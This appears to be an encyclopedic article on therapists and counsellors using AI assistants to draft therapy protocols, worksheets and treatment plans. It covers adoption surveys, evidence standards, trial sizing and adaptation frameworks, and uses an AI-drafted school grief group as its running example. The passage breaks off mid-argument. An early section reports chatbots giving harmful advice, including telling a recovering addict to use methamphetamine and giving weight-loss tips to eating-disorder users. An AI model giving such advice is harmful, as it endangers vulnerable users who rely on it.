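# AI as a co-designer of therapies that people then deliver

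## What it means for an AI to co-design a therapy

An AI co-designs a therapy when it supplies part of the treatment's content or structure, and a practitioner decides what to use and delivers the result to clients. The AI here is an assistant, a product that uses a language model to answer written requests. It may be a general product such as ChatGPT or one that a company sells to clinics. Psychotherapists, counsellors, social workers, rehabilitation staff and special education teachers use such assistants. Their clients usually don't interact with the assistant, and may not know that it helped produce the worksheet they are given.

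An intervention is anything a practitioner does with a client to change health, behaviour or functioning. Here it mostly means talking therapies, rehabilitation programmes and psychoeducational courses, which teach people about a condition and how to cope with it. A protocol is the written instructions for what happens in an intervention, in what order, for how long and with whom. Practitioners often call a published protocol a manual. The identifiable parts of a protocol are called components, such as a breathing exercise or exposure, in which a client faces a feared situation in planned steps.

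A curriculum is a protocol in the form of a course, with lessons, learning goals and exercises. Schools and prevention programmes tend to use curricula. A group format sets out how to deliver an intervention to several clients at once, including how many join, who leads, how long they meet and whether newcomers can enter halfway. It also affects the intervention itself, because group members hear one another's stories and react to them, which cannot happen in individual sessions.

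### Neither a chatbot therapist nor a note-taker

Much of the public argument about AI and mental health concerns chatbots that talk to clients directly. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reported an American Psychological Association survey in which as many as 77% of US psychologists said that their patients use AI, some for companionship and many for mental health support. Lloyd (2026), in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits*, describes two of the known failures. In a simulated exchange, a chatbot suggested that a fictional user recovering from methamphetamine addiction take a little of the drug to stay awake at work. The US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa, after reports that it gave users weight-loss advice. No professional reviewed the chatbot's text before the user read it in either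 case. Lloyd points out that a chatbot answers to no licensing board, code of ethics or supervisor. All three still apply when a licensed counsellor hands out an AI-drafted worksheet.

Software that only writes notes does not co-design a therapy, because a note describes treatment that has already happened. The software records a session or takes dictation, then drafts the entry for the client's file. Most of the psychiatrists in the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) did not use AI, and clinical notes were the most common use among those who did. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since a file also holds the goals for the coming months, and an assistant that proposes those goals has some influence on what the client does next.

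Practitioners tend to judge a use of AI in therapy by who speaks to the client. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, analysed free-text comments from 354 mental health professionals in 25 countries. The commenters broadly accepted AI for worksheets, homework exercises and self-monitoring tools, and rejected it for direct therapeutic work. Blease and colleagues conclude that the commenters welcome AI at the margins of therapy but not at its centre. But homework is not marginal in a therapy that asks clients to practise between sessions. The commenters' standard therefore allows co-design even where the assistant wrote most of what the client will do.

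Kuang, Pope and Zhang interviewed 18 US therapists in early 2025 for *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. The therapists regarded brainstorming intervention ideas and drafting homework as low-stakes work because they could easily correct any mistakes. But therapists can only correct mistakes they notice, and a badly chosen order of sessions may look sensible on the page and so be harder to catch than a clumsy sentence on a handout.

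### Four degrees of contribution

"The therapist used AI" can describe very different practices, and it helps to separate them by how much of the therapy's design comes from outside any tested protocol.

**Finding** means that the practitioner asks for an existing, tested protocol and the assistant points to one. A counsellor might ask which published programmes treat panic attacks in adults, then buy the manual and follow it. The assistant influences the choice but adds nothing to the therapy. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that social workers used AI this way to look up evidence-based interventions and best practices, and stressed that they had to verify the results. Made-up references are one reason to verify. Three of the 12 clinicians interviewed for *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental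 Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (Johnson, 2026) raised this problem.

**Rewording** changes the language of the material but keeps its content and order. One therapist whom Kuang and colleagues interviewed had ChatGPT translate a breathing exercise into Spanish for a client. Another asked it for a worksheet that put ideas from several books into lay terms and added reflection questions. The translation is purely rewording, but the reflection questions in the worksheet are new material, which the therapist described as part of the same request.

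**Adapting** means that the practitioner deliberately changes a tested intervention to suit other clients, another setting or another format. A therapist might ask an assistant to cut a twelve-session programme for depressed adults to six sessions for teenagers at school. The assistant would then have to propose what to drop and which examples to replace. US schools write an individualized education program, or IEP, for each pupil with a disability who needs one. Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025) lists choosing specific accommodations among the things special educators do with AI. This is only a loose parallel, because an accommodation changes how a pupil learns or sits a test, which adapts ordinary teaching rather than a tested therapy.

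**Inventing.** The assistant combines components from several interventions, or makes up new ones, and the result is not a version of any single tested intervention. A rehabilitation worker might ask for a course that joins sleep advice, assertiveness practice and a new card game about relapse. Such a course belongs in this degree rather than a lower one even if most of its components are familiar, because nobody has tested them together. Social workers told Borah and colleagues that they brainstorm group therapy activities and workshop content with AI, and some of that material presumably belongs here.

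The amount of text an AI writes is a poor guide to its degree of co-design. A forty-page translation is still rewording, while a single added sentence that has group members do something new is a small invention. Practitioners also don't always know which degree applies. Someone who asks for a tested protocol may get a text that the model composed on the spot, with a plausible name and session plan, and mistake it for an existing protocol.

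### How common it is

The broadest survey so far is *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026). Between January and March 2026, it covered 766 professionals who provide psychotherapy in 30 countries; the free-text comments above come from the same people. Of the 766, 54.6% had at some point deliberately used generative AI in their psychotherapy practice. Among those users, 41.9% (about 23% of the whole sample) had used it to help with treatment planning, and 39.7% (about 22%) to produce psychoeducational materials. In the whole sample, 81.1% had received no professional training in AI during the previous twelve months. Because the survey asked about training only in the past year but about AI use over a whole career, these figures cannot show how many users are untrained.

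Surveys that ask whether therapists have ever used AI count those who tried ChatGPT once. Johnson, who surveyed 278 Australian clinicians between September 2025 and April 2026, asked how often they had used AI for each task in the past eight weeks. Only 6.5% used it daily for treatment planning, and another 22.3% used it weekly. For client education, the figures were 9.4% and 25.2%. Estimates of how many clinicians use AI for planning therefore depend on the threshold. More than a quarter of the sample used it at least weekly, but nearly three quarters (204 clinicians) had enough experience of it to rate it against a human. Of those 204, 39.2% thought AI was better than a human at planning and 31.9% thought it was worse, though these opinions are weak evidence of the quality of the plans.

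Swedish psychologists seem more restrained in their use of generative AI. Vernmark (2026), a survey published in November 2026, collected responses from 1,077 people, including students and interns, in January and February. About 30.5% used generative AI professionally every day or every week, most commonly to find information and check facts. More than a third had never used it in their work. If that pattern holds elsewhere, much ordinary use goes no further than looking things up.

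American surveys add other professions and some sense of direction:

- **Psychologists.** According to ICT Health's *Psychologists embrace AI, but concerns over safety intensify* (2025), 56% of the 1,742 psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey had used AI tools in the past year, against 29% in 2024. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* has more detail on a sample of 528 from October 2025. Of the 294 who used AI at work, 25.2% produced psychoeducational materials with it and 21.1% generated recommendations. Nearly all users, 96.6%, reviewed or edited the output before official use, though the survey does not reveal what they checked it against.
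- **Special education teachers.** Education Week (2025) reported on a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, which included 275 of them. In the 2024–25 school year 57% used AI to help with IEPs or similar accommodation plans, up from 39% a year earlier.
- **Social workers.** Of the 1,179 whom Borah and colleagues surveyed, 63.5% used AI in their current role, and 12.0% used tools "for generating new client interventions".

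That last figure is the closest anyone has come to counting invention, but it is still a rough measure because "new" could mean new to the world or only new to this client. A respondent who had asked for a well-known relaxation exercise could honestly have ticked the box.

"Treatment planning" is ambiguous in the same way. A treatment plan names the client's problems, the goals and the means of reaching them, and an assistant can contribute to any of these. Kuang and colleagues classed the uses of three therapists they interviewed as treatment plan formulation, but the example quoted for that group, "wording a treatment plan goal", is rewording at most. Other practitioners go further. Seven of the 12 clinicians in Johnson's interviews described brainstorming or planning support, and one would type in a complex client's problems to see what ChatGPT came up with. Blease and colleagues acknowledge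 that their survey did not capture how AI entered the planning or whether anyone verified the output. The 41.9% therefore combines, in unknown proportions, people who used AI to polish a sentence and people who adopted a whole course of treatment from it.

Therapists can also co-design treatment with AI in ways that may not be labelled "treatment planning". Five of Johnson's 12 interviewees had made psychoeducation or workshop materials with AI, and six of the 18 therapists in the study by Kuang and colleagues had used it for personalised homework. These uses count as co-design because a workshop is an intervention and homework is a component of one.

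Blease and colleagues and Johnson both used convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could reach and who chose to reply, rather than random samples drawn from a full list of the profession. Just over half of the 766 professionals worked in Germany, and 98% worked in high-income countries. The Australian study recruited partly through university posters and LinkedIn. Its respondents averaged 36 years old, and 58% were women, compared with 81% of Australia's psychologists. Clinicians interested in AI are probably more likely to open a survey about it, which would push the figures up. Blease and colleagues give a range of 51.0% to 58.1% around their 54.6%, but that range accounts only for chance variation in sampling. Recruiting more respondents from the same mailing lists would not correct a bias in who is on them.

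These samples can therefore show only that co-design happens in many places and several professions, and that it reaches material clients receive. Both findings look solid, since they appear in surveys with quite different recruitment. The samples can't show what share of all therapists co-design or how countries rank, and nobody has measured how many practitioners go as far as adapting or inventing. The fieldwork ended by April 2026, and use roughly doubled in a year among American psychologists, so the figures may well be too low by now.

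### A running example

School counsellors are a useful case because they run groups, often without a specialist colleague nearby, and because their profession already encourages co-design with AI. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Effectively Implement School Counseling Interventions and Programs* (Warren, 2026) uses a case example to explain how counsellors can write prompts and use the output to guide interventions and programmes. The American School Counselor Association's *AI in School Counseling Program* includes a beginners' session on using AI to create a careers lesson and the assessment that pupils take before and after it.

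In a hypothetical case, a 14-year-old at a secondary school has died. Two weeks later, the school counsellor tells an AI assistant about the death and asks for an eight-session group for the pupil's 14-year-old classmates. The counsellor doesn't mention how the pupil died, which classmates were close friends, or whether any were struggling before the death, and doesn't ask for a tested programme.

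Within a minute, the assistant returns a complete draft of eight weekly fifty-minute meetings for up to ten pupils, with timed agendas, handouts and a letter to parents. The first meeting sets the group's rules. The second and third teach emotion-regulation skills for noticing and managing strong feelings, such as slow breathing and naming the feeling. In the fourth, fifth and sixth, pupils take turns retelling the event, including where they were when they heard about it, what they saw and what they remember most sharply. The last two meetings turn to memories of the classmate and saying goodbye. Every meeting ends with peer sharing, in which pupils respond to what the others have said.

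The counsellor recognises all three main components (retelling, skills and sharing) from training courses and books. No published protocol combines them in this order, at this length, for this age group and this kind of loss. The draft is therefore an invention in the sense above, although it is laid out like a manual and the request might have been mistaken for a search. The counsellor changes a few phrases and moves the breathing exercise into the first meeting. The counsellor now has to decide whether to run the group, and a colleague at a neighbouring school has asked for a copy of the draft.

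## What counts as evidence that a therapy works

Evidence that a therapy works has to separate the change the therapy causes from the change that would have happened anyway, which is hard to do in everyday practice. Suppose the counsellor runs the grief group and most of the pupils feel better after eight weeks. The counsellor and many of the pupils would credit the group, but much of the distress would have eased over those two months whatever the school did, because the group starts two weeks after the death, when distress is probably near its worst.

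### Why experience misleads

In a 2014 paper, the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues listed reasons ineffective therapies can appear to work. These reasons include natural recovery (as with the bereaved pupils), regression to the mean, placebo effects, dissatisfied clients dropping out, and selective memory.

Regression to the mean is the least intuitive of these. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, so a high score on a distress questionnaire partly reflects a lasting problem and partly a bad week. By the time they fill in the questionnaire again, the bad week has usually passed. Suppose the population averages 10 on a distress scale, new clients average 18, and scores taken eight weeks apart correlate at 0.6. The clients start 8 points above the population mean, and 0.6 of that gap is expected to remain after eight weeks. Their expected average is then 10 + 0.6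 × 8 = 14.8, an improvement of 3.2 points without any treatment.

That is a large change by the standards of therapy research. If the scale's standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) is 5, the improvement is 0.64 SD, and psychologists conventionally call 0.5 SD a medium effect. The calculation assumes that clients came because of a high score, or the state behind it, and that the population as a whole stayed the same. Clients who come because of a years-long problem would regress less toward the mean.

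A placebo effect is improvement that comes from expecting help and receiving attention. Clients do feel better, but a different programme might have helped them just as much, so their improvement is weak evidence that the particular exercises work.

Dropout can even reverse a comparison between treatments. *Defining Empirically Supported Therapies* (Chambless and Hollon, 1998) gives an example with two imaginary treatments. Of the clients who finish treatment A, 70% improve, compared with 50% for treatment B. But half of A's clients drop out, and only a tenth of B's do. As a result, 35% of the clients who start A finish it and improve, compared with 45% for B. A practitioner who sees only the clients who stay would wrongly prefer A.

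Memory makes it harder for therapists to judge whether a therapy works, because they recall the client who sends a thank-you card more easily than the one who stopped replying. Mindful's *Flawed Thinking* describes a 2012 study in which therapists in private practice placed their own effectiveness at the 80th percentile on average, and a quarter placed themselves at the 90th. Most of these ratings must have been at least partly wrong.

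A fair comparison removes most of these errors. When clients are randomly assigned to receive the therapy or not, both groups recover naturally and regress to the mean at the same average rate, so the difference between them at the end estimates what the therapy added. The choice of comparison group matters too. A waiting list controls for the passage of time, but clients on it get no attention and have little reason to expect improvement. A supportive group that meets as often as the therapy sessions also controls for attention and, if its members find it credible, for expectation.

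Researchers also have to compare the treated and untreated groups directly. Chambless and Hollon warn against the common shortcut of declaring a treatment superior because the treated group improved significantly from its starting point and the untreated group did not. The treated group may have barely passed the significance test and the untreated group barely missed it, even though they improved by almost the same amount.

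### What the professional standards require

The American Psychological Association's task force (2006), in *Evidence-Based Practice in Psychology*, defined evidence-based practice as combining the strongest research available with the practitioner's own expertise, in light of the client's characteristics, culture and preferences. The association had adopted this definition as policy in 2005. It approved its first comprehensive guidelines for evidence-based practice in 2021, according to a later article, *Evidence-based practice in psychology* (2023). The Canadian Psychological Association's version adds that practitioners should monitor and evaluate their services throughout treatment. The American Physical Therapy Association amended its own position, *Evidence Based Practice*, in 2025.

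All of this concerns how a practitioner makes decisions about a client. "Empirically supported treatment" is a narrower term for a specific treatment that controlled research has shown to work for a specific problem. A panel listing such treatments asks whether a given treatment works for, say, panic disorder, while a practitioner asks what research would help a particular client, which may include research on assessment or on the relationship between therapist and client.

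The task force also said that practitioners should not assume that unstudied treatments work or that they don't, since such treatments are "simply untested to date". The counsellor's draft is one of these treatments, so neither a critic nor a user has enough evidence to be confident about it.

Psychologists still use Chambless and Hollon's criteria for an empirically supported treatment. A study must compare the treatment with no treatment, a placebo or another treatment, using a randomised trial, a controlled single-case experiment, or a design in which one group alternates between periods with and without treatment. The treatment must do significantly better than the comparison, or match an established treatment in a study large enough to detect a moderate difference. The researchers must follow a manual or its equivalent, define reliably who took part and for what problem, use reliable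 and valid outcome measures, and analyse the data properly.

The manual is on the list because nobody can repeat a test of an undefined treatment. AI-drafted protocols tend to meet this requirement easily. The counsellor's draft has timed agendas and handouts, so another school could run much the same group, but the draft meets none of the other requirements.

Chambless and Hollon's 1998 criteria accept a waiting list as the comparison. The earlier task force, whose list they revised, gave only a "probably efficacious" label to treatments that had beaten a waiting list in two experiments. Chambless and Hollon relaxed this rule because they considered a treatment that reliably helps to be clinically valuable, whatever causes the benefit. They kept a higher label for treatments that beat a placebo or a genuine rival treatment.

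*Empirically Supported Treatment* (Tolin, McKay and colleagues, 2015) argues that counting positive studies sets too low a bar, because a treatment could qualify with two favourable studies even if five others found it no better than placebo and ten found it worse. This is a little harsh, since evaluators using the 1998 version of the criteria were supposed to weigh the whole literature and go with the preponderance of well-controlled data. But that version did not require a systematic review, a search by set rules for every relevant study, and without one an evaluator may miss the studies in which the treatment failed.

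Tolin and colleagues propose that a panel start with a systematic review, normally no more than two years old, and check its studies for bias. The panel would then recommend the treatment at one of three levels. Tolin and colleagues count both symptoms and daily functioning, such as school attendance, as outcomes.

| Scheme | Label | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Chambless and Hollon | Possibly efficacious | One qualifying study, with no conflicting evidence |
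| Chambless and Hollon | Efficacious | Superior results in at least two independent research settings |
| Chambless and Hollon | Efficacious and specific | The same, against a placebo or a genuine alternative treatment |
| Tolin and colleagues | Weak recommendation | Only low-quality evidence of a meaningful effect, or better evidence of an effect that may be too small to matter |
| Tolin and colleagues | Strong recommendation | Moderate- or high-quality evidence of a meaningful effect on symptoms or functioning |
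| Tolin and colleagues | Very strong recommendation | High-quality evidence of a meaningful effect on both, lasting at least three months after treatment, plus one good study in ordinary practice |

In the 2015 scheme, a treatment without a systematic review gets no recommendation, so even a new protocol with one excellent trial would usually have to wait for a review.

The quality ratings in the lower half of the table come from GRADE, a system that guideline writers across medicine use to state how far they trust a body of evidence. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), gives its four levels. High certainty means the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low certainty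 means it may well be substantially different, and very low certainty means it probably is. The raters grade each outcome separately, so a therapy may have moderate-certainty evidence for symptoms and very low-certainty evidence for school attendance. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. It loses levels if the studies are at risk of bias, have inconsistent or imprecise results, or address a somewhat different question, or if unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished.

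In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tie certainty to a threshold. Raters can ask how sure they are that a treatment has any effect, or that the effect is large enough for patients to care about. In one example, a drug treatment for pneumonia prevents an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 6 to 52. The whole range is above zero, so imprecision gives no reason to doubt that the drug saves some lives. But if a panel decides that only a reduction of 10 or more is important, certainty is lower because the range includes smaller reductions. The same trials therefore give stronger evidence that the drug works than that it works well enough to matter to patients. A sentence such as "research supports this technique" doesn't distinguish between these two claims.

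No study has tested the counsellor's draft, so there is no evidence for raters to assess using GRADE. There may be good trials of adults retelling a traumatic event in individual therapy. Raters could consider those trials but would mark them down for indirectness, because 14-year-olds in a school group are a different population in a different setting.

### "Evidence-based", "evidence-informed" and "consistent with theory"

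Programme descriptions often use "evidence-based", "evidence-informed" and "consistent with theory" interchangeably. In the sense that matters to a client, a protocol is evidence-based if researchers have tested that specific protocol against a fair comparison, in people similar to the client, and it helped. "Evidence-informed" has no agreed definition, but it most usefully describes a protocol whose designers drew on research to choose the components, without anyone having tested the whole. "Consistent with theory" is weaker still, and means only that someone can explain why the protocol ought to work.

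The counsellor's draft is at most evidence-informed, because nobody has tested its components together. Even that label would be generous until the counsellor has checked which studies support each component, since a language model can produce them without consulting any research.

A plausible theory is also a poor substitute for a test, since theories and test results often disagree. Prolonged exposure, a form of exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, is well studied, yet Tolin and colleagues cite a review concluding that how it works remains unclear. The Society of Clinical Psychology labels a treatment "controversial" if it works but the claims about why it works conflict with the research, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Theory is useful for choosing what to test. Language models produce reasons fluently, so the rationale for a therapy they draft deserves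 even less weight than usual.

Evidence-based practice can include an untested intervention. A rehabilitation worker whose client has a rare combination of problems may search the research, find no tested programme, and put together the best plan available with the client's informed agreement. That can be evidence-based practice under the 2006 definition, but the plan is still untested. A colleague who receives it later without that history could easily misread "developed through evidence-based practice" to mean that the plan had been tested.

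### From an idea to a tested therapy

Health researchers have mapped the work between a first draft and an established treatment. Science of Behavior Change, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), sets out the six stages of the NIH Stage Model:

- Stage 0 is basic science, such as research on how adolescents remember a frightening event.
- Stage I covers creating, refining or adapting an intervention and trying it out in a pilot.
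- Stage II tests efficacy, meaning whether the intervention works under controlled research conditions.
- Stage III repeats that test with practitioners from ordinary services.
- Stage IV tests effectiveness, meaning whether the intervention works in everyday settings.
- Stage V studies how to spread the intervention and get services to use it.

Researchers can also move back through the stages. If ordinary practitioners can't deliver the sessions properly in Stage III, researchers return the protocol to Stage I for changes. Even if an intervention works when its inventors deliver it, Onken and colleagues regard its development as incomplete until practitioners in the community can deliver it with fidelity, meaning as the protocol specifies.

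In the grief group's case, the assistant did the first part of Stage I, writing the draft, in under a minute. It did not refine the draft using pupils' reactions or run a pilot, and the later stages have not begun. Drafting used to take experts months, and it is probably the easiest part to speed up, because the rest depends on people attending sessions and researchers following them up. When the neighbouring colleague asks for a copy, the draft is about to go straight from early Stage I to the spread that belongs in Stage V.

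The UK Medical Research Council's 2021 framework covers similar ground for complex interventions, those with several interacting parts. It has four phases: developing or identifying the intervention, assessing feasibility, evaluation and implementation. Researchers who follow it should study how an intervention interacts with its setting as well as whether it works on average. For example, the same handouts may have different effects in a school group led by a counsellor who also taught the pupil who died than in one led by a stranger. Research can begin at any phase, so researchers can evaluate a programme that schools already run without redesigning it from scratch.

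Researchers could run a feasibility study quickly. A few groups would be enough to learn something useful about whether parents consent, whether pupils keep attending after the first retelling session, and whether counsellors can get through the agenda in fifty minutes. They would not be enough to estimate whether the programme helps.

### What a trial of the grief group would need

The trial would recruit schools that had recently lost a pupil and randomly assign each group of pupils to the AI's draft programme or to a plain supportive group of the same length. All pupils would complete a distress questionnaire before the programme, at the end and at least three months later. Someone who didn't know which programme a pupil had attended would conduct any interviews.

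Suppose the draft is better than the supportive group by 0.3 SD, a fairly small but worthwhile difference. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the trial detects the effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. The standard formula for the number of pupils per arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The effect size enters as a square, so a trial looking for an effect half as large would need four times as many pupils.

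The formula assumes that pupils' outcomes are independent, but pupils in the same group share a leader and listen to one another, so their outcomes tend to be similar. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 if groupmates are no more alike than pupils in different groups to 1 if they all have identical scores. To account for it, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the group size. For groups of eight and an assumed ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, which raises the sample from 175 to about 236 pupils per arm. Rounding up to whole groups gives 30 groups, or 240 pupils, in each arm.

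The whole trial therefore needs 60 groups and 480 pupils, before allowing for dropout. A counsellor running two groups a year would need thirty years to complete it. The 0.05 is also an assumption, and it could be too low for a programme in which pupils describe a death to each other and one member's distress can easily spread to the rest. At 0.10, the requirement rises to 38 groups per arm.

Therapy researchers have often used much smaller samples. Chambless and Hollon cite a 1989 analysis in which the median trial had 12 clients per condition. By the formula above, a trial of that size has 80% power only for differences of about 1.1 SD, far larger than one would expect between two reasonable therapies. Chambless and Hollon estimate that detecting a medium effect of 0.5 SD takes roughly 50 clients per condition. That figure fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one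 direction. The formula used here gives 63 because it is two-sided, which suits a programme that could do harm.

Harm is even harder to detect. If 2% of pupils in the supportive group become seriously worse and the retelling sessions raise that to 5%, a trial would need nearly 600 pupils per arm to detect the increase reliably, even before allowing for grouping. The 480-pupil trial could therefore show that the draft helps on average but miss that it more than doubles the number of pupils who become seriously worse. This is a strong reason to track individual outcomes as well as averages, and to pool harm data across trials.

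### What one practitioner can find out

A single counsellor can't run that trial, but can do better than rely on impressions. The simplest way is routine outcome measurement, in which every client completes the same short questionnaire at regular intervals, ideally at each session. The counsellor may then see from the results that a pupil is getting worse while there is still time to stop the retelling, refer the pupil or change the plan. The questionnaires also provide a record that doesn't depend on memory and includes pupils who later drop out.

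Small changes on such a questionnaire are often noise. Chambless and Hollon describe a method that counts a change in a client's score as reliable only if it is larger than measurement error would be likely to produce. On a scale with a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.8, the threshold is 1.96 × 5 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 6 points. A pupil whose score drops from 18 to 10 has therefore reliably improved, while a drop from 18 to 15 is too small to count. But even a reliable change can have a cause other than the programme, such as natural recovery, so improving scores alone do not show that the programme worked.

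A first run in which nobody gets seriously worse does not show that a therapy is safe. If a counsellor leads one group of eight and sees no such cases, the true rate of serious worsening could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Six such groups without a case would lower that upper limit to about 6%.

Single-case designs go further, because they let each client, or each small group, serve as its own comparison. The practitioner measures the problem repeatedly before treatment to establish a baseline. Chambless and Hollon want at least three measurements, with the problem stable or getting worse before treatment. Repeated measurements also help with regression to the mean, since much of the drop from an unusually bad first score will happen before treatment begins.

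In an ABAB design, the practitioner alternates between baseline periods (A) and treatment periods (B). If the problem improves during each treatment period and stops improving or returns during the second baseline period, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. A special education teacher could test a reward system for finishing classwork this way. The design doesn't work for the grief group, because pupils can't take back stories they have told and don't lose the skills they have learned when the lessons stop.

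A multiple-baseline design avoids this by having three clients begin measurement together but start treatment at different times. Each should improve only after their own treatment starts. The counsellor could do the same with three small groups. But the design is a bad fit for recent bereavement, because it needs a stable baseline and the pupils' distress is already falling. Some pupils would also have to wait for help so that the graph is easier to read. The method would suit long-standing exam anxiety much better.

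Experts disagree about how much single-case experiments are worth as evidence. Under the 1998 criteria, a controlled single-case experiment that shows benefit in at least three participants can make a treatment "possibly efficacious", and similar results from a second, independent research group can establish its efficacy. The Society of Clinical Psychology also accepts a series of carefully controlled single-case studies. Tolin and colleagues agree that these designs can show cause and effect but would not base a recommendation on them alone, because results from a few participants are weak evidence about everyone else. Readers also disagree about what the graphs show, and in a school the person reading them is likely to be the one who commissioned the programme and hopes it works. A careful series is a good reason to seek a larger test before sending the protocol to fifty schools.

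### The argument that most therapies work about equally well

Some psychologists would say that this testing matters less than it seems. In 1997, the psychologist Bruce Wampold and colleagues pooled studies that compared bona fide therapies with one another and found roughly equal results. Bona fide therapies are, broadly, treatments based on psychological principles and delivered in earnest by trained therapists, as opposed to sham sessions set up as a control. The finding is nicknamed the Dodo Bird verdict, after the character in *Alice in Wonderland* who declares that everyone has won a race and all must have prizes (Lilienfeld, 2007).

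*Psychotherapy and Placebos* (Blease, 2018) sets out the usual explanation, the common-factors hypothesis, which holds that outcomes depend mainly on what therapies share. The shared factors usually proposed are a warm and trusting relationship, a believable account of the problem, and the hope that comes from working on it. Lilienfeld describes an extreme form of the hypothesis, in which the choice between therapies for adult disorders hardly matters and differences in outcome come from the therapist, the client and how the two get on.

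*The Other Side of the Coin*, an article on placebos and their harmful counterparts in therapy, reports findings that genuine psychotherapy does only slightly better than a placebo pill or non-directive support. It adds that the differences researchers find depend heavily on which treatment they favoured and on whether the treatments were similarly structured, for example in the number and length of sessions.

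The new group has a kind, trained counsellor, a draft that clearly explains to pupils what they are doing, and sessions that offer attention and company. If these produce most of the benefit, the argument goes, the exact mixture of components is unimportant and the group should help about as much as any other. On this view, an untested protocol carries little risk.

But Wampold and colleagues compared therapies that already had a following and had made it into trials, so their result is little evidence about therapies that never got that far. Applying it to a protocol that an assistant has just written assumes that the protocol resembles the therapies they compared in the ways that matter, and that would have to be tested. The verdict as Lilienfeld states it is also about adults, while the pupils are 14.

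Defenders of specific treatments add that content clearly matters for some problems. Chambless and Hollon cite a study of clients with phobias, most of whom had agoraphobia, in which therapists got better results by following a set exposure protocol than by tailoring treatment to each client. They caution that this may not hold for other problems. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that any sincere therapy will do, and against the assumption that practitioners improve a protocol by adjusting it. Two treatments can also look equal because a trial had too few clients to detect a difference. Pooling many trials reduces this problem, so small sample sizes weaken the equivalence finding but don't overturn it.

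The evidence of harm is a stronger objection to the low-risk argument. The equal average benefit of established therapies doesn't limit how bad an untested one can be. Critical incident stress debriefing was a popular intervention for trauma victims, delivered by well-meaning people. Mindful reports that controlled studies found it ineffective and sometimes harmful, so warmth and a believable explanation evidently did not make it safe.

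The common-factors view also gives little reason to run this draft. If relationship, attention and hope produce the benefit, a plain supportive group would provide them too, and the three sessions of retelling would add risk for little expected gain. If the retelling has an effect of its own, it could help or harm recently bereaved 14-year-olds, and the counsellor has no way of knowing which. Either way, the supportive group looks like the better choice until someone has tested the draft.

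## When a changed therapy becomes a new one

The counsellor could object that the draft is not really untested. Therapists have used breathing exercises, retelling and group sharing for decades, and all three appear in programmes that have done well in trials. Whether those trials support the draft depends on how far a therapy can change before the evidence for the original stops applying. Some change is unavoidable, because no trial included this counsellor or these pupils. If any difference made the evidence irrelevant, nobody could ever use a trial to choose a treatment.

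### Fidelity, adaptation and drift

Full fidelity means following the tested protocol exactly. Departures from it are either deliberate, called adaptations, or unplanned, called drift. An example of drift is a group leader who skips the role-play one week to save time and by the end of the year has stopped doing role-plays at all. A therapy needs its core components in order to work, but it can keep its effect without a peripheral one, such as a cartoon on a handout.

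*The FRAME* (Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) sets out a system for recording all such changes. A full record has eight entries: when the change happened, whether it was planned, who decided on it, what changed, for whom, what type of change it was, whether the core components stayed intact, and why the change was made. The types include tweaks, added elements, a looser structure and drift.

Suppose a therapist asks an assistant to cut a twelve-session depression programme to six sessions for teenagers at school. Most of the record is easy to fill in. The therapist planned the change before delivery, it affects the content for every client, and the reason is the length of the school term. The seventh entry, whether the change is fidelity-consistent, is harder. Stirman and colleagues call a change fidelity-consistent if it preserves the core components, and they suggest consulting the research,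 the treatment's developer and any evaluation data to decide. Other researchers ask whether each component still serves its function, so a video could replace a handout if clients learn the same thing from it. Stirman and colleagues also added an "unknown" code for cases where neither theory nor evidence shows whether a component is core, and this code probably fits much of what the assistant dropped.

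A record of this kind contains a judgement about the changes but doesn't measure their effect. *Examining cultural adaptations of the savvy caregiver program for Korean American caregivers* describes 32 changes to a course for people looking after relatives with dementia, all coded as fidelity-consistent. This careful work makes it more likely that the adapted course helps, but only outcome data from the caregivers could confirm it.

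In the ADAPT guidance, *Adapting interventions to new contexts*, Moore, Campbell and colleagues (2021) consider an adapted intervention new when its mechanisms, the processes by which it produces change, are substantially different. They recommend that teams making such a change, or adding new components to an existing programme, also follow the guidance for developing interventions from scratch. They count combining evidence-informed components into a new whole as development too.

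For changes short of that, the need for a new evaluation depends on how uncertain the team is that the earlier evidence still applies. The adapted version may need a new study of its effects if uncertainty is high, while services may start using it and monitor the results if uncertainty is low. Teams that adapted Football Fans in Training, a weight-loss programme for men, for other countries and sports ran studies ranging from simple non-randomised designs to full randomised trials.

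Surface resemblance between settings is a poor guide to that uncertainty. ASSIST, a smoking prevention programme, was evaluated in schools in England and Wales. It later ran into difficulties in Scotland because far fewer people there smoked by then. Moore and colleagues suggest that Colombia, where smoking in schools is common, may be closer to the original setting because the similarity that matters is how many people smoke.

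ADAPT has no numerical threshold and leaves the adaptation team to judge whether the mechanisms have changed. That is reasonable for a team that includes researchers, practitioners and members of the public, but a counsellor working alone with an AI assistant has no other person to question their judgement.

### The argument from tested components

The counsellor's objection can be written out as an argument:

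1. Trials support each component of the programme.
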